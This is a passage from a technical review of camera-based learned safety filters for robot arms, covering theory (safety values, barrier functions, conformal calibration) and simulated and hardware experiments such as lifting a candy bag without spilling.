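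When the five-state bag is in state 1, a lift has a predicted value of 0.2 under the graded margin. If recent predictions have been accurate, a switching filter with its threshold at zero allows the lift. If they have been off by about one state, the region covers states 1, 2 and 3, the lowest value in it is −0.5, and the filter blocks the lift. This method needs no ensemble, and it can catch errors that all of an ensemble's members would make. But the filter becomes more cautious only after its predictions have started to miss, which may be too late if the bag is yanked up sharply.

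## What the theory guarantees and what it assumes

Safety values and barrier rules come from control theory, which provides proofs for them. The proofs assume that engineers know the robot's exact state, the exact effect of every action and the exact failure set. A filter that works from camera images has none of this information, so only parts of the proofs apply to it.

### The guarantee with exact knowledge

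If a state has a positive safety value V, the recursion implies that the state's own margin and the value of the best next state are both at least V. The positive margin means that no failure has happened. Some action leads to a next state with a value of at least V, so the same reasoning applies at every later step, and the robot can stay out of the failure set forever. A switching filter with its threshold at zero extends this protection to any base policy.

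The argument holds for every solution of the recursion, even the faulty table that gives all five states of the candy bag the value −1. A filter built on that table would be useless because it would treat every state as lost, but it would never classify a dangerous state as safe. The true safety value also guarantees that no sequence of actions can avoid failure from a state with a negative value. An exact filter therefore blocks an action only if that action would make failure unavoidable.

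A barrier filter has a similar proof. Its function B must be positive only outside the failure set, and wherever B is positive, some action must keep its next value at or above α times its current value. If the filter allows only such actions, B after t steps is at least αᵗ times its starting value. With α = 0.85, B can fall by about 80% in ten steps, but it never reaches zero. The exact safety value can serve as B because the best action never lowers it. In practice, B can get so close to zero that a small error in the model can cause a failure.

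Both proofs assume that the robot starts in a state with a positive value and that every action has exactly the predicted effect, so they don't cover cases such as someone bumping the table.

Discounting weakens the guarantee because it can raise a state's value but never lower it, which can make the state look safer than it is. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues trained LatentCBF with a discount factor γ of 0.995. With a yes/no margin, this γ would cause a state to be rated safe even if failure were certain 139 or more steps later, or about nine seconds at 15 steps per second. Nine seconds is long enough to foresee a spill but may be too short for a pan that overheats slowly.

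### What a camera-only filter replaces

| The proof needs | The filter has | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| the exact state | the encoder's latent state | a full and an empty opaque bottle look the same |
| the exact dynamics | a transition model learned from recordings | a car that enters a forbidden region jumps to safety in the prediction |
| the exact failure set | a classifier trained on labelled images | candy lands where neither camera can see it |
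| the exact safety value | a critic trained inside the world model | the critic scores an action that it rarely met in training |
| the best action | an actor trained against that critic | a rescue works only in the model's predictions |

A threshold above zero makes up for some of these errors. The candy-bag filter's threshold of 0.3 would be enough if the critic's score were always within 0.3 of the true value. But nobody knows how large the critic's errors are, because nobody can compute the true value for a bag of candy.

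Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues concede that LatentCBF cannot have a formal guarantee because it relies on learned latent states, learned dynamics and reinforcement learning. They also assume that failures are always recognisable in the images. Seo and colleagues call the assurance in UNISafe "component-level" because it covers only the detection of unfamiliar predictions, not the whole filter. They assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances or visual distractions.

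### How fast the safety value can change

LatentCBF does come with one theorem, which links the slope of the safety value to the slope of the margin:

L_V ≤ L_m · max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γ·L_f) }

Here L_m is the most that the margin can change per unit of distance between two states, and L_V is the same limit for the safety value. L_f is the largest factor by which one step of the dynamics can increase the distance between two nearby states when the robot takes the same action in both. The theorem requires γ·L_f to be less than 1.

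The proof compares two states a distance d apart. If only their margins contribute to the difference in their values, that difference is at most L_m·d. If the next states also contribute, it is at most (1 − γ)·L_m·d + γ·L_V·L_f·d. L_V is the smallest slope limit that works for all pairs of states, so it is at most (1 − γ)·L_m + γ·L_f·L_V. Solving for L_V gives the fraction in the theorem.

The condition is restrictive. With γ = 0.995, L_f must stay below about 1.005, so one step can increase the distance between two states by at most about half a percent. If the dynamics never push states apart (L_f ≤ 1), the value is no steeper than the margin. The value can be 1.7 times as steep as the margin at L_f = 1.002, and 4.9 times as steep at 1.004. With γ = 0.9999, which the original candy-bag filter used, the limit on L_f falls to 1.0001.

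A pencil balanced on its tip shows why the condition is needed. Suppose its tilt doubles at every step, so L_f is 2, and its margin is 1 minus the tilt, with a floor at −1. Without discounting, a perfectly upright pencil stays up and has a value of 1, while a pencil with the slightest tilt falls over and has a value of −1. The value jumps although the margin changes gradually. Something similar happens in manipulation when one grasp of a bag holds and an almost identical one slips. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that contact can make the bound weak, and that world models may not meet the theorem's assumptions at all.

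When the conditions hold, a gradual margin gives a barrier filter early warning. If the value can fall by at most 0.1 per step, it takes at least nine steps to fall from 0.9 to zero, and the filter can correct the motion at any of them. A classifier that jumps between −1 and 1 has a very large L_m, so the theorem does not rule out the value dropping all at once.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the value's slope, so it doesn't prove that a steep margin always produces a steep value. The team's broader conclusion that a smooth barrier function requires a smooth margin also rests on its experiments. A gentle slope doesn't make the value correct either. A margin of 1 for every image, including images of spilled candy, has a slope of zero and satisfies the theorem. The theorem also describes the exact solution of the discounted recursion, while the robot uses a critic's estimate of it.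 L_m is also uncertain in practice, because the gradient penalty encourages a gentle slope without enforcing a limit.

### How often UNISafe raises a false alarm

*Conformal calibration* uses held-out trials to set a threshold that keeps a chosen error rate below a target, and it does not require an accurate model. If 50 old scores and one new score come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 51. Statisticians call such scores *exchangeable*.

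Seo and colleagues use this to set the threshold above which UNISafe treats a predicted transition as unfamiliar. Suppose they held out 99 recorded trajectories and chose 5% for both error rates. For each trajectory, they would find the uncertainty score that only 5% of its steps exceed. The threshold would be the 95th smallest of these 99 scores. A new trajectory from the same source would then have at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of its steps are flagged as unfamiliar. They compute one score per trajectory because the steps within a trajectory depend on each other.

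This bounds false alarms on familiar motions, but not how many unfamiliar motions go undetected. A detector that never raised a flag would satisfy the same bound. In a simulated driving task, Seo and colleagues raised the calibrated threshold by 0.3, which can only reduce false alarms, and the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised fell from 95% to 43%.

They also argue that a flagged transition can reliably be treated as unfamiliar because the detector rarely flags familiar ones. That doesn't follow if unfamiliar transitions are even rarer than these false flags. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 transitions, 10 of them unfamiliar, and the detector flags all 10 along with 5% of the rest. It then flags about 60 transitions, of which only 10 are unfamiliar.

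### How often the rice shield lets a spill through

Kim and colleagues calibrated for the opposite error, where the shield accepts a motion that spills rice. They let a diffusion policy tip a filled bottle 50 times without a filter. For each spill, they recorded the highest failure probability the world model had predicted for the motion that caused it. They chose a target rate of 0.12 for this error.

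The appendix gives each spill the score 1 minus that probability, so a high score marks a spill that the model thought unlikely. The threshold comes from the score with rank

⌈(50 + 1) · (1 − 0.12)⌉ = ⌈44.88⌉ = 45

counting from the smallest. The 45th smallest of 50 scores belongs to the sixth smallest failure probability, and the shield accepts a motion only if its predicted probability is below that number. A new spilling motion falls below it if it takes one of the six lowest places among 51, which has a probability of 6/51, or 11.8%. The seventh smallest would have given 7/51, or 13.7%, which is over the target.

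The sixth smallest probability was 0.02 for the model with only a colour camera and 0.24 for the model that also had a touch sensor. The same 6/51 applies to both, but the colour-only shield has to stop every motion with a predicted spill risk of 2% or more. The calibration doesn't limit how often a shield stops an empty bottle, so a shield that blocked everything would cause no spills and meet the target.

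The bound is also an average over all sets of 50 calibration spills the team might have recorded. By the same ranking argument, about one set in twenty would give a threshold that lets through more than 20% of spilling motions. The bound applies only to spilling motions, so the share of accepted motions that end in a spill also depends on how often the bottle is full.

### When the filter changes the trials

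Both bounds assume that future trials resemble the calibration trials. That is doubtful for a safety filter, since its purpose is to change the robot's behavior.

The assumption is reasonable in the rice experiment because Kim and colleagues stopped each trial when the shield first intervened or after a spill. Until the shield intervenes, the arm moves exactly as it would without one, so each shielded trial matches an unshielded one up to the point where it ends. It can spill only if the shield accepts the motion that causes the spill. If the bottles, lighting and policy are the same as during calibration, the 6/51 bound applies. The measured rate of 7 spills in 50 trials is compatible with that bound.

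In use, a robot would continue its task after the shield intervenes. If the shield halts the bottle halfway through a tilt and returns control to the diffusion policy, the policy plans from a position that none of the calibration trials included, and it may try to pour again. If it made ten attempts, each with an independent 6/51 chance of a spill, the chance of at least one spill would be 71%. Real attempts with the same bottle would probably not be independent, but the calibration does not bound the chance of a spill over the whole series. A person controlling the robot with a joystick adds another difficulty, because people learn which movements a filter allows.

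UNISafe's calibration has the same weakness. It assumes that new trajectories come from the same source as the world model's training recordings, but a filtered run mixes the base policy's actions with those of a fallback policy that produced none of those recordings.

*When World Models Lie* uses *adaptive conformal inference* to adjust its filter to recent prediction errors instead of relying on a fixed calibration. Over a long run, the share of predictions that miss by more than the filter allows for approaches the target, even if conditions change, but the method doesn't bound the chance of such a miss at any particular step.

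### Proofs in learned state spaces

In *Safety Certification in the Latent Space Using Control Barrier Functions and World Models* (2025), Anand and Kolathaya try to recover a guarantee like the exact one by learning a barrier function from labelled latent states. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues point out that this approach needs labels for a set of states in which the robot can remain safe for ever. To label an image of an unspilled bag this way, a person would have to know whether the arm could still prevent a spill, which is what the safety value is meant to determine.

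*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which a barrier function that works in the latent model also protects the real system. Let e be the largest difference between the real motion of the latent state and the model's prediction, L the steepest slope of the barrier, and r the rate at which the barrier rule lets it shrink. Model error can push the barrier below zero, but never below −L·e/r. If every latent state with a barrier value of at least −L·e/r is safe, the real system stays safe forever.

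In the simulated example, two vehicles must stay 4.5 units apart while an unmodelled disturbance of up to 1 unit per second pushes one of them. With L = 1 and r = 2, the necessary allowance is 0.5, so the controller keeps them 5 units apart.

The limit e has to hold at every state in the region, which is much harder to establish than a good average. The encoder must also never map an unsafe state to the same latent state as one that the barrier treats as safe. The encoder takes the true state as its input, and Lutkus and colleagues leave control from images to future work. They wrote the encoder by hand in the vehicle example. For a learned encoder in a task of balancing a pole on a cart, they checked the conditions on a grid of points and noted that this was not a rigorous verification.

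The requirement about shared latent states is the hardest to meet with a camera. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows that even a perfect latent model doesn't help if it leaves out a quantity that safety depends on. In one of the paper's simulations, a cart balances a pole on a track that extends 2 m to either side of the centre. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. In two runs the pole starts with the same tilt, but one cart starts at rest in the centre and the other starts 1.5 m from the centre, moving at 0.5 m/s. The latent states and actions are identical throughout both runs, yet the carts leave the track at opposite ends, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8. A monitor that reads only latent states and actions can't tell the runs apart, however much data it is trained on.

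A guarantee is possible if the hidden quantity can reduce safety by only a limited amount. Mootz and colleagues define D as the largest drop in true safety between a reference state and any other state with the same latent state. The filter must keep its barrier above D and also allow for model error. For an opaque bottle, D covers the difference between empty and full, which can use up the whole margin.

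The team estimated D for 60 small encoders of the cart and pole. Half were trained with an extra penalty that applied when the cart's position could not be read from the latent state. On a scale where the centre of the track scores 1 and its ends score 0, the penalty cut the median estimate of D from 0.80 to 0.03. A usable safe region remained for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the penalty and for none of the 29 ordinary ones that the team could assess. The model's prediction error did not reflect this difference, and was on average slightly higher for the encoders trained with the penalty. All 59 kept the cart on the track in the trials, so the penalty changed what the theory could certify rather than how the cart behaved. These encoders also received the true state, and the estimates of D are not proofs because they came from samples.

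*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) starts from images. Its planner surrounds each predicted latent state with a region that should contain the real one, and accepts a plan only if all these regions stay inside a calibrated safe set. To keep the risk of leaving the regions below 10% over a ten-step plan, it allows 1% per step, and calibrating this requires at least 99 held-out transitions. The guarantee covers one plan of fixed length, not all future time.

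Nath and colleagues state that the guarantee requires prediction errors during operation to be exchangeable with those in the calibration data. They try to ensure this by randomising the starting states and goals in their recordings. A planner that searches for good outcomes may still favour motions whose results the model overestimates. The method also calibrates on single transitions, and neighbouring transitions in a recording depend on each other, so 99 transitions from a few recordings contain less information than 99 separate trials. The constraints in their simulated examples are a height limit for a cube and an angle limit for a joint, and an engineer could write both as formulas.

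## Experiments in simulation

In a simple simulation, researchers can calculate the exact safety value and check a learned filter against it, whereas a hardware trial with a bag of candy shows only whether the candy stayed in. More complex simulations have no exact value for comparison, but the simulator still records every failure, including those no camera sees, and can repeat a test hundreds of times without breaking anything.

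Repeats matter because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. The filtered candy-bag policy failed in 4 of 15 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 55% for its true failure rate. If it had failed in 200 of 1,000 runs, the interval would be 18% to 23%.

### Checking the learned value on a car

Nakamura and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated car that moves at a constant 1 m/s and can turn left, turn right or go straight. It must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The car's state consists of three numbers, two for position and one for heading, so a standard numerical method can solve the safety recursion at every point of a fine grid over all possible states.

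The team trained two filters with the same reinforcement learning method and compared them with this solution. One received the car's true state, the true dynamics and the exact margin. The other received a small image and the heading, and learned inside a world model built from 2,000 random drives.

| Share of all states | Filter with the true state | Filter with images |
|---|---|---|
| safe, and rated safe | 77.1% | 75.9% |
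| unsafe, and rated unsafe | 20.9% | 21.7% |
| unsafe, but rated safe | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| safe, but rated unsafe | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| F1 score | 0.987 | 0.984 |

The F1 score combines the share of "safe" ratings that are correct with the share of safe states that the filter rates safe, and a perfect score is 1. A filter that rated every state safe would still score 0.88 here, so the separate errors are more informative. The image-based filter accepted fewer unsafe states but rejected more safe ones.

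They then tested the fallback policies from 250 starting points where the exact controller always avoids the obstacle, so any crash is an error of the learned policy. The image-based policy kept the car safe in 240 cases and the policy with the true state in 246. The image-based filter was better at recognising unsafe states, yet its fallback policy crashed more often, so accurate detection of unsafe states does not guarantee that the fallback policy will avoid a crash.

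Gaps in the training data can make a filter too cautious or too confident. When Nakamura and colleagues left all right turns out of the recordings, the filter rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. Seo and colleagues instead left out failures. None of their 1,000 recorded drives entered the forbidden region, so the world model predicted that the car would jump back to safety.

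In that test, UNISafe recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. Seo and colleagues also tried a detector that checks only whether the predicted latent state looks familiar, which recognised only 56% of the unsafe states. It finds nothing unusual once the car has jumped in the prediction, because the car is then in an ordinary place. A similar detector that also took the action into account recognised 87% of the unsafe states.

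A repeat of the comparison used a round obstacle and recordings of 1,000 careful drives and only 50 random ones. From 181 difficult starts, with the car pointing towards the obstacle, UNISafe kept the car safe more often than the plain latent filter.

### How strongly a filter corrects the car

LatentCBF is meant to prevent failures with smaller corrections. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues tested it on a car with two round obstacles and a narrow gap between them. The base policy was a diffusion policy trained on 200 demonstrations, some of them unsafe. It avoided both obstacles in 41 of 100 drives.

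| Margin | Filter | Average correction to the turn rate | Drives without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | none | 41% |
| yes/no | switching | 1.5 | 97% |
| yes/no | barrier | 1.3 | 97% |
| graded | switching | 2.0 | 100% |
| graded | barrier | 1.1 | 100% |

The turn rate could range from −2 to 2, so a correction of 2.0 equals the change from driving straight to turning as hard as possible. All four filters prevented nearly every collision, and a difference of three drives in 100 could be due to chance.

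The team reports that the barrier filter reduced the average correction by 45% with the graded margin and by 13% with the yes/no margin, each compared with a switching filter using the same margin. The 45% reduction is large partly because the graded switching filter made the largest corrections of all. The graded barrier filter's corrections were 27% smaller than those of the original design, a switching filter with a yes/no margin. Corrections varied widely within each test, with standard deviations of about 1.

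The graded margin had a clearer effect on other results. It reduced the largest jump in the margin between two time steps from 1.2 to 0.17 and classified failures about as accurately as the yes/no margin. With the graded margin, the setting α, which determines how early a barrier filter acts, also affected the size of the correction. When the team lowered α from 0.95 to 0.7, the average correction rose from 1.1 to 1.3 with the graded margin and stayed at 1.3 with the yes/no margin.

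The averages include only steps where a filter changed the action, so they don't show whether the gentler filter intervened more often. The comparison also counts collisions but not how often the car reached its goal, so a drive that stalled in front of the gap would count as a success.

### Lifting a block from between two others

The block task described earlier, in which an arm lifts a green block from between two red ones, has no exact safety value to compare with, but the simulator records the blocks' tilt, which shows whether a trial failed. Nakamura and colleagues trained the base policy with DreamerV3, which uses reinforcement learning inside a world model. They rewarded the policy for lifting the block and penalized it for toppling a red one. They adjusted the reward weights to get a good policy, but it still learned to lift the block even when that knocked a red one over.

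They then ran the policy from 50 starting positions, with and without filters. The comparison filter, SQRL, comes from constrained reinforcement learning, methods meant to keep the risk of failure under a limit. It used the same world model and failure classifier as the latent filter.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
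| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The stricter SQRL setting prevented only three more failures than the looser one and had 30 fewer safe successes. This is probably because of how its critic defines risk, which is 1 if a block falls at the current step and otherwise slightly less than the expected risk at the next step. If the fallback policy would topple a block in 7 of 100 attempts from some state, the risk there is about 0.07, so a limit of 0.1 allows that state but a limit of 0.05 does not.

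The gripper can't reach the green block without coming close to the red ones, so almost every useful action carries some risk. When the risk limit is below that level, the filter switches to a fallback policy that only reduces risk, which it can do by staying away from the blocks. This starts the same cycle as with the five-state bag, and the run ends with the robot stalled.

The latent filter is less likely to get caught in this cycle because its values are mostly close to 1 or −1. A 7% chance of an unavoidable fall would lower a value of 1 to about 0.86, far above the filter's threshold of 0.4. However, Nakamura and colleagues report results only for that threshold. The table shows that SQRL is sensitive to its limit, but not how a stricter threshold would affect the latent filter.

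The improvement over the unfiltered policy is also uncertain. Failures fell from 18 to 10 in 50 trials. If the two sets of trials were independent, two equally safe controllers would differ by at least that much in about one comparison in ten.

### Pulling a block out of a stack

Seo and colleagues ran a larger test with 1,000 random starting positions. A simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. They again trained the base policy with DreamerV3 and built the world model from 3,000 of the policy's recorded attempts, both safe and unsafe.

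| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Stall | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| latent filter trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with total instead of model uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe reduced failures from 30% to 20%, a drop too large to be chance with this many trials. It did so by intervening about five times as often as the plain filter. Most of the prevented failures became stalls, so safe success rose only from 68% to 72%.

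The version in the last row had the lowest failure rate. Its uncertainty score does not subtract the spread caused by random events, so the filter treats naturally unpredictable contacts as unfamiliar, and it overrode half of all steps. More than a quarter of its trials ended in a stall.

The filter trained only on successful attempts had no toppled blocks in its training data and treated anything unfamiliar as a failure. It came within one point of UNISafe on safe success and stalled much less often, but it failed in 28% of trials. A user who considers a fallen block far worse than an unfinished task would prefer UNISafe, while one who considers them equally bad would find little difference between the two filters.

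Seo and colleagues also tested whether a generally pessimistic critic could replace the uncertainty measure. They used two existing methods, CQL and COMBO, which lower the estimated value of actions missing from the recordings. CQL overrode 2% of steps and failed in 33% of trials. COMBO overrode 55% of steps and still failed in 41% of trials, the same rate as with no filter.

### Rules written as sentences

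Both 2026 studies used only simulated arms. Tabbara and colleagues tested their language-conditioned filter on three tasks. In one, the arm carries a block to a goal and must avoid the objects named in a sentence, such as a milk carton or a wine bottle. In another, it wipes dirt off a table under the same kind of rule. In the third, it stacks coloured blocks in a given order, and the rule names the block to grasp next.

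The base controllers were simple programs that ignored the rule. The stacking program always reached for the nearest block, and the team placed the blocks so that the nearest was always the wrong one at the start. The table gives the results over 50 scenes per task for the single filter that handles all rules from images.

| Task | Task success, unfiltered → filtered | Rule kept, unfiltered → filtered | Steps overridden |
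|---|---|---|---|
| carry a block | 100% → 40% | 24% → 54% | 18% |
| wipe the table | 62% → 6% | 16% → 28% | 13% |
| stack three blocks | 0% → 52% | 0% → 80% | 32% |
| stack four blocks | 0% → 0% | 0% → 64% | 69% |

For wiping, task success is the average share of dirt removed. In the carrying and wiping tasks, the arm often jitters in front of an obstacle because the program follows a fixed path, the filter keeps pushing the arm back, and neither plans a route around the obstacle. When two forbidden objects stand close together, steering away from one can make the arm hit the other.

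A second version of the filter received the exact positions of all objects, so comparing the two versions shows how much of the problem comes from perception. In the wiping task, exact positions reduced the collision rate from 72% to 48%. The arm still removed only 9% of the dirt, so poor vision can't explain most of the loss in cleaning performance. Camera images also caused errors, because an arm in front of an obstacle can look the same as an arm touching it from one viewpoint.

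The study counts a trial as a success if the block arrives, even if the arm hit something on the way. Without the filter, every block arrived and 24% of the trials had no collision, so the rate of safe success (arrival without a collision) was 24%. With the filter, that rate could be anything up to 40%, so the separate success and collision rates don't show whether it improved.

In the stacking tasks, the filter usually guided the gripper to the correct block, but the stack often remained unfinished. In most of these failures, the filter had moved the gripper into a pose from which the program could no longer grasp the block. With four blocks, the arm also knocked over blocks it had already stacked, since the rule covered stacking order but not collisions. The rule is unusual as a safety constraint because it counts every position away from the correct block as a failure. The filter therefore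 did part of the task, overriding 69% of the steps with four blocks.

Another test checked whether the filter avoided only the object named in the sentence or avoided everything. Each scene contained one named and one unnamed object, and the program drove the arm towards each in turn. In the carrying task, the arm touched the unnamed object in 74% of runs and the named one in 26%. With objects missing from the filter's training, the figures were 60% and 52%, so most of the difference disappeared.

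The filter's training still depended on the simulator, which supplied the exact distance to each forbidden object even for the version that used images. The eleven vision-language models the team tried as labellers were not reliable enough to replace the simulator. On 250 images with failures and 250 without, the best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, labelled 76% of all images correctly but detected only 56% of the failures. Five of the models output "no failure" for almost every image. Newer models may do better, but a filter trained on labels like these would learn to treat many failures as safe.

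### Finding the obstacles through the policy's attention

A robot told to pick up a bowl has to touch the bowl and avoid everything else, so a collision filter needs to know which object the policy is aiming for. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify this object using the vision-language-action model itself. These models contain many *attention heads*, small units that give more weight to some parts of the input than to others. They found that one head in π0.5 concentrates on the part of the image that shows the object the arm is about to approach.

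Their filter, KNOWS, works in four steps:

1. A separate image network finds the objects in the camera view, and depth measurements give their positions.
2. The filter surrounds each object with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, whose position it updates at every step.
3. It adds up the head's attention on each object over recent steps, divides by the object's size in the image, and removes the highest-scoring object from the list of obstacles. If the lead is too small, every object remains an obstacle.
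4. A barrier filter changes the arm's motion as little as possible while keeping the gripper's ellipsoid away from the others. If no such motion exists, the arm stops.

The method needs no world model or learned safety value, because it calculates the distance between two ellipsoids with a formula. The team chose the attention head using four recorded runs and kept it for all the tests.

The KNOWS experiments used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with added obstacles, and ran 50 episodes per task. An obstacle either stood near the target, stood in the arm's path, or moved for 1.5 seconds during the episode. The comparison filter took exact obstacle data from the simulator at the start and never updated it. The table averages the results over the four task groups.

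| Obstacle | Filter | Task success | Collision | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near the target | none | 55% | 88% | 12% |
| near the target | fixed at the start | 73% | 18% | 63% |
| near the target | KNOWS | 68% | 24% | 60% |
| in the arm's path | none | 58% | 77% | 20% |
| in the arm's path | fixed at the start | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| in the arm's path | KNOWS | 71% | 31% | 54% |
| moving | none | 69% | 76% | 21% |
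| moving | fixed at the start | 64% | 71% | 26% |
| moving | KNOWS | 69% | 27% | 56% |

With stationary obstacles, both filters raised task success as well as safety, presumably because many collisions had made the task fail. KNOWS came close to the filter that had exact information, except in long tasks with an obstacle in the path, where its safe success rate was 24%, against 43% for the other filter. KNOWS was clearly better with moving obstacles, where the other filter was still keeping the robot away from a place that the obstacle had left.

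KNOWS still collided in about a quarter of the episodes. Park and colleagues give two main reasons. The filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow or upper arm can hit something. Errors in the measured positions also make some ellipsoids too small or misplaced.

They also found that the attention signal can warn of a failed task. In 80 long episodes with the comparison filter, they measured how strongly the head focused on the target early in each episode. A randomly chosen successful episode had a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

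### Soft bags, grains and liquids

All the manipulated objects in these tests are rigid, and the simulated wine bottle contains no liquid. Tabbara and colleagues included spilling in the definition of failure they gave the vision-language models, but the simulator's labels cover only contact and toppling.

Nakamura and colleagues wrote in 2025 that available simulators were inadequate for complex interactions such as those with liquids, so they learned the candy bag's behaviour from recordings. A simulator that moved every sweet separately would still need the right values for friction and the bag's stiffness, which determine whether the sweets jam or slide. With the wrong values, a thousand runs would give a precise failure rate that doesn't apply to the real bag.

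The exact comparison from the car test can't be extended to such objects either, because the grid would be too large. A grid with 100 points for each of the car's three variables has a million points. One rigid block needs 12 variables for its position, orientation and speeds, which gives 10²⁴ points, and a bag contains dozens of sweets, each with its own variables.

The simulated tasks also leave out hidden contents. Tabbara and colleagues describe their tasks as fully observable, and their filter uses only the current images, so its results don't show how a filter would handle an opaque bottle that may be full or empty.

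A simulator can also hide a filter's delay, because it can pause while the filter computes. Tabbara and colleagues' method takes about 220 milliseconds to choose an action, but the arm needs a new command every 50 milliseconds. Executing the fallback policy's action directly takes about 43 milliseconds, but this cut the success rate for stacking three blocks from 52% to 33%. With a real arm, a container's contents keep moving during the delay. Water in the 4 cm cup described earlier would complete about three-quarters of a swing in 220 milliseconds.

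## Hardware tests on spilling

The candy-bag filter of Nakamura and colleagues ran on a Franka Research 3, a seven-joint research arm, fitted with a 3D-printed gripper. An open bag of red Skittles lay on a wooden tabletop. A wrist camera and a scene camera each recorded a 256 × 256 pixel image 15 times a second, and the filter made decisions at the same rate.

The team tested this trained filter, unchanged, on three base policies: a person, a diffusion policy taught a bad grasp, and a diffusion policy taught a good one.

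### A person at the controls

The operator moved the gripper with a Meta Quest Pro, a virtual-reality headset with hand tracking, and could handle the bag in any way. Without the filter, the operator gripped the closed end, pulled up sharply and spilled the candy. With the filter, the same pull took the safety value below the threshold of 0.3, so the fallback policy took over. The bag stayed low and no candy fell out.

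When the operator held the bag by its closed end and moved it from side to side, the filter slowed the motion but let it continue. A switching filter can only pass an action or replace it, so the slowing probably came from the filter rapidly alternating between the operator's commands and the fallback policy's. The filter never intervened when the operator lifted the bag by its open end.

These were demonstrations, and the team gives no count of attempts or spills. A person also adapts to a filter after a few tries, and may handle the bag differently during a filter test. Nakamura and colleagues turned to learned policies partly to remove that bias.

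### A policy trained to make the mistake

To get a base policy that spills reliably, the team sealed the bag's opening from the inside and recorded 100 demonstrations in which a person gripped the bag by its closed end and lifted it. Nothing fell out, but a diffusion policy trained on these recordings lifted it the same way when the bag was open.

The strong policy was trained on 100 demonstrations of a person gripping an open bag by the middle and lifting it without a spill. Each policy ran with and without the filter until it had grasped the bag 15 times. Attempts that missed the bag were left out.

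| Base policy | Filter | Trials with a spill | Size of the spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak | none | 11 of 15 (73%) | often about 85% of the bag |
| weak | latent safety filter | 4 of 15 (27%) | one candy in three trials, 24% of the bag in the fourth |
| strong | none | 1 of 15 (7%) | one candy |
| strong | latent safety filter | 1 of 15 (7%) | one candy |

The filter reduced the weak policy's spills by 64%, and the remaining spills were much smaller. On their project page, Nakamura and colleagues attribute the loss of one or two candies to the cameras' limited view. The cameras can't show where the candies lie inside the bag, so the robot can't detect whether one is resting just behind the opening.

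The strong policy grasped and lifted the bag in all 15 trials with the filter, as it did without the filter. This is good evidence that the filter does not block safe lifts, at least when the grasp stays well away from danger.

Nakamura and colleagues counted the weak policy's spills but not how often it got the bag off the table. No candy fell in 11 filtered trials, but the robot may have stalled in some or all of them. Stalls seem likely because the policy knew only the closed-end grasp, and a fallback policy that prevents a lift from that grasp does not find a better one.

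Some of the filter's training recordings showed the arm spilling candy while picking up the bag, so the trials with the weak policy also tested the filter on a familiar kind of mistake. They show that the filter could stop such a spill when the controller that started it was not used in training.

### Other bags and other candy

All of the filter's training recordings showed a red Skittles bag on a wooden table. To find out how much the filter depended on that scene, the team replayed one recorded motion under new conditions, with the bag in the same starting position each time. They knew the motion to be unsafe. Replaying a fixed motion avoids confusing the filter's effects with the policy's, because a diffusion policy might have moved differently on seeing a purple bag, which could have changed the outcome.

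| What changed | What happened with the filter |
|---|---|
| green bag (Sour Skittles) | no spill |
| purple bag (Wild Berry Skittles) | no spill |
| black cloth over the table | no spill |
| M&M's Classic | spill, although the filter had begun to act |
| M&M's Peanut | spill |
| M&M's Peanut Butter | the arm lifted the bag; no spill reported |

For the three changes of appearance, the filter intervened in much the same pattern as with the red bag and left the scene in the same final state. For the M&M's, the safety value changed over time in a noticeably different way. The team does not say how many times it ran each condition, so each result is best read as a single case.

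Nakamura and colleagues suggest that their filter can handle changes in appearance but not changes in dynamics. Its pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, appears to treat bags of different colours as the same kind of object. As evidence, they reduced the 384 numbers for each image patch to the three combinations that vary most and displayed these as red, green and blue. All the bags came out in the same colour.

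The transition model had no such preparation. It learned how bags move from the team's own recordings, which contain only one product. The team reports that the M&M's bags were stiffer and more like paper, and that their contents weighed different amounts. A model trained only on limp bags can't be expected to predict correctly how a stiff one will tip.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because M&M's and Skittles bags differ in both appearance and dynamics. The visualisation covers only three components, so the encoder may still separate the bags in other components. The result for the Classic bag, where the filter reacted before the candy came out, has at least two possible explanations. The transition model may have predicted the spill too late, or the fallback policy may have attempted a rescue that works only with a soft bag.

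Three tests would help to separate these possibilities:

- Swap the contents and the stiffness. The team could fill a red Skittles bag with M&M's, or stiffen it from the inside, and loosen an M&M's bag until it folds like the other. If dynamics are the problem, spills should follow the stiffness and the weight, whatever is printed on the bag.
- Compare prediction errors. The transition model's error on a recorded M&M's lift is easy to measure. It should be much larger than for the green Skittles bag. If it isn't, the fault lies somewhere else, perhaps in how the critic scores the new images.
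- Retrain one part. The team could add some M&M's recordings to the transition model's data, train a new critic and fallback policy inside it, and leave the encoder alone. If the spills stop, the encoder was good enough all along.

### Changing the dynamics on purpose

Later experiments come closer to such a test because they change how things move while the objects stay the same.

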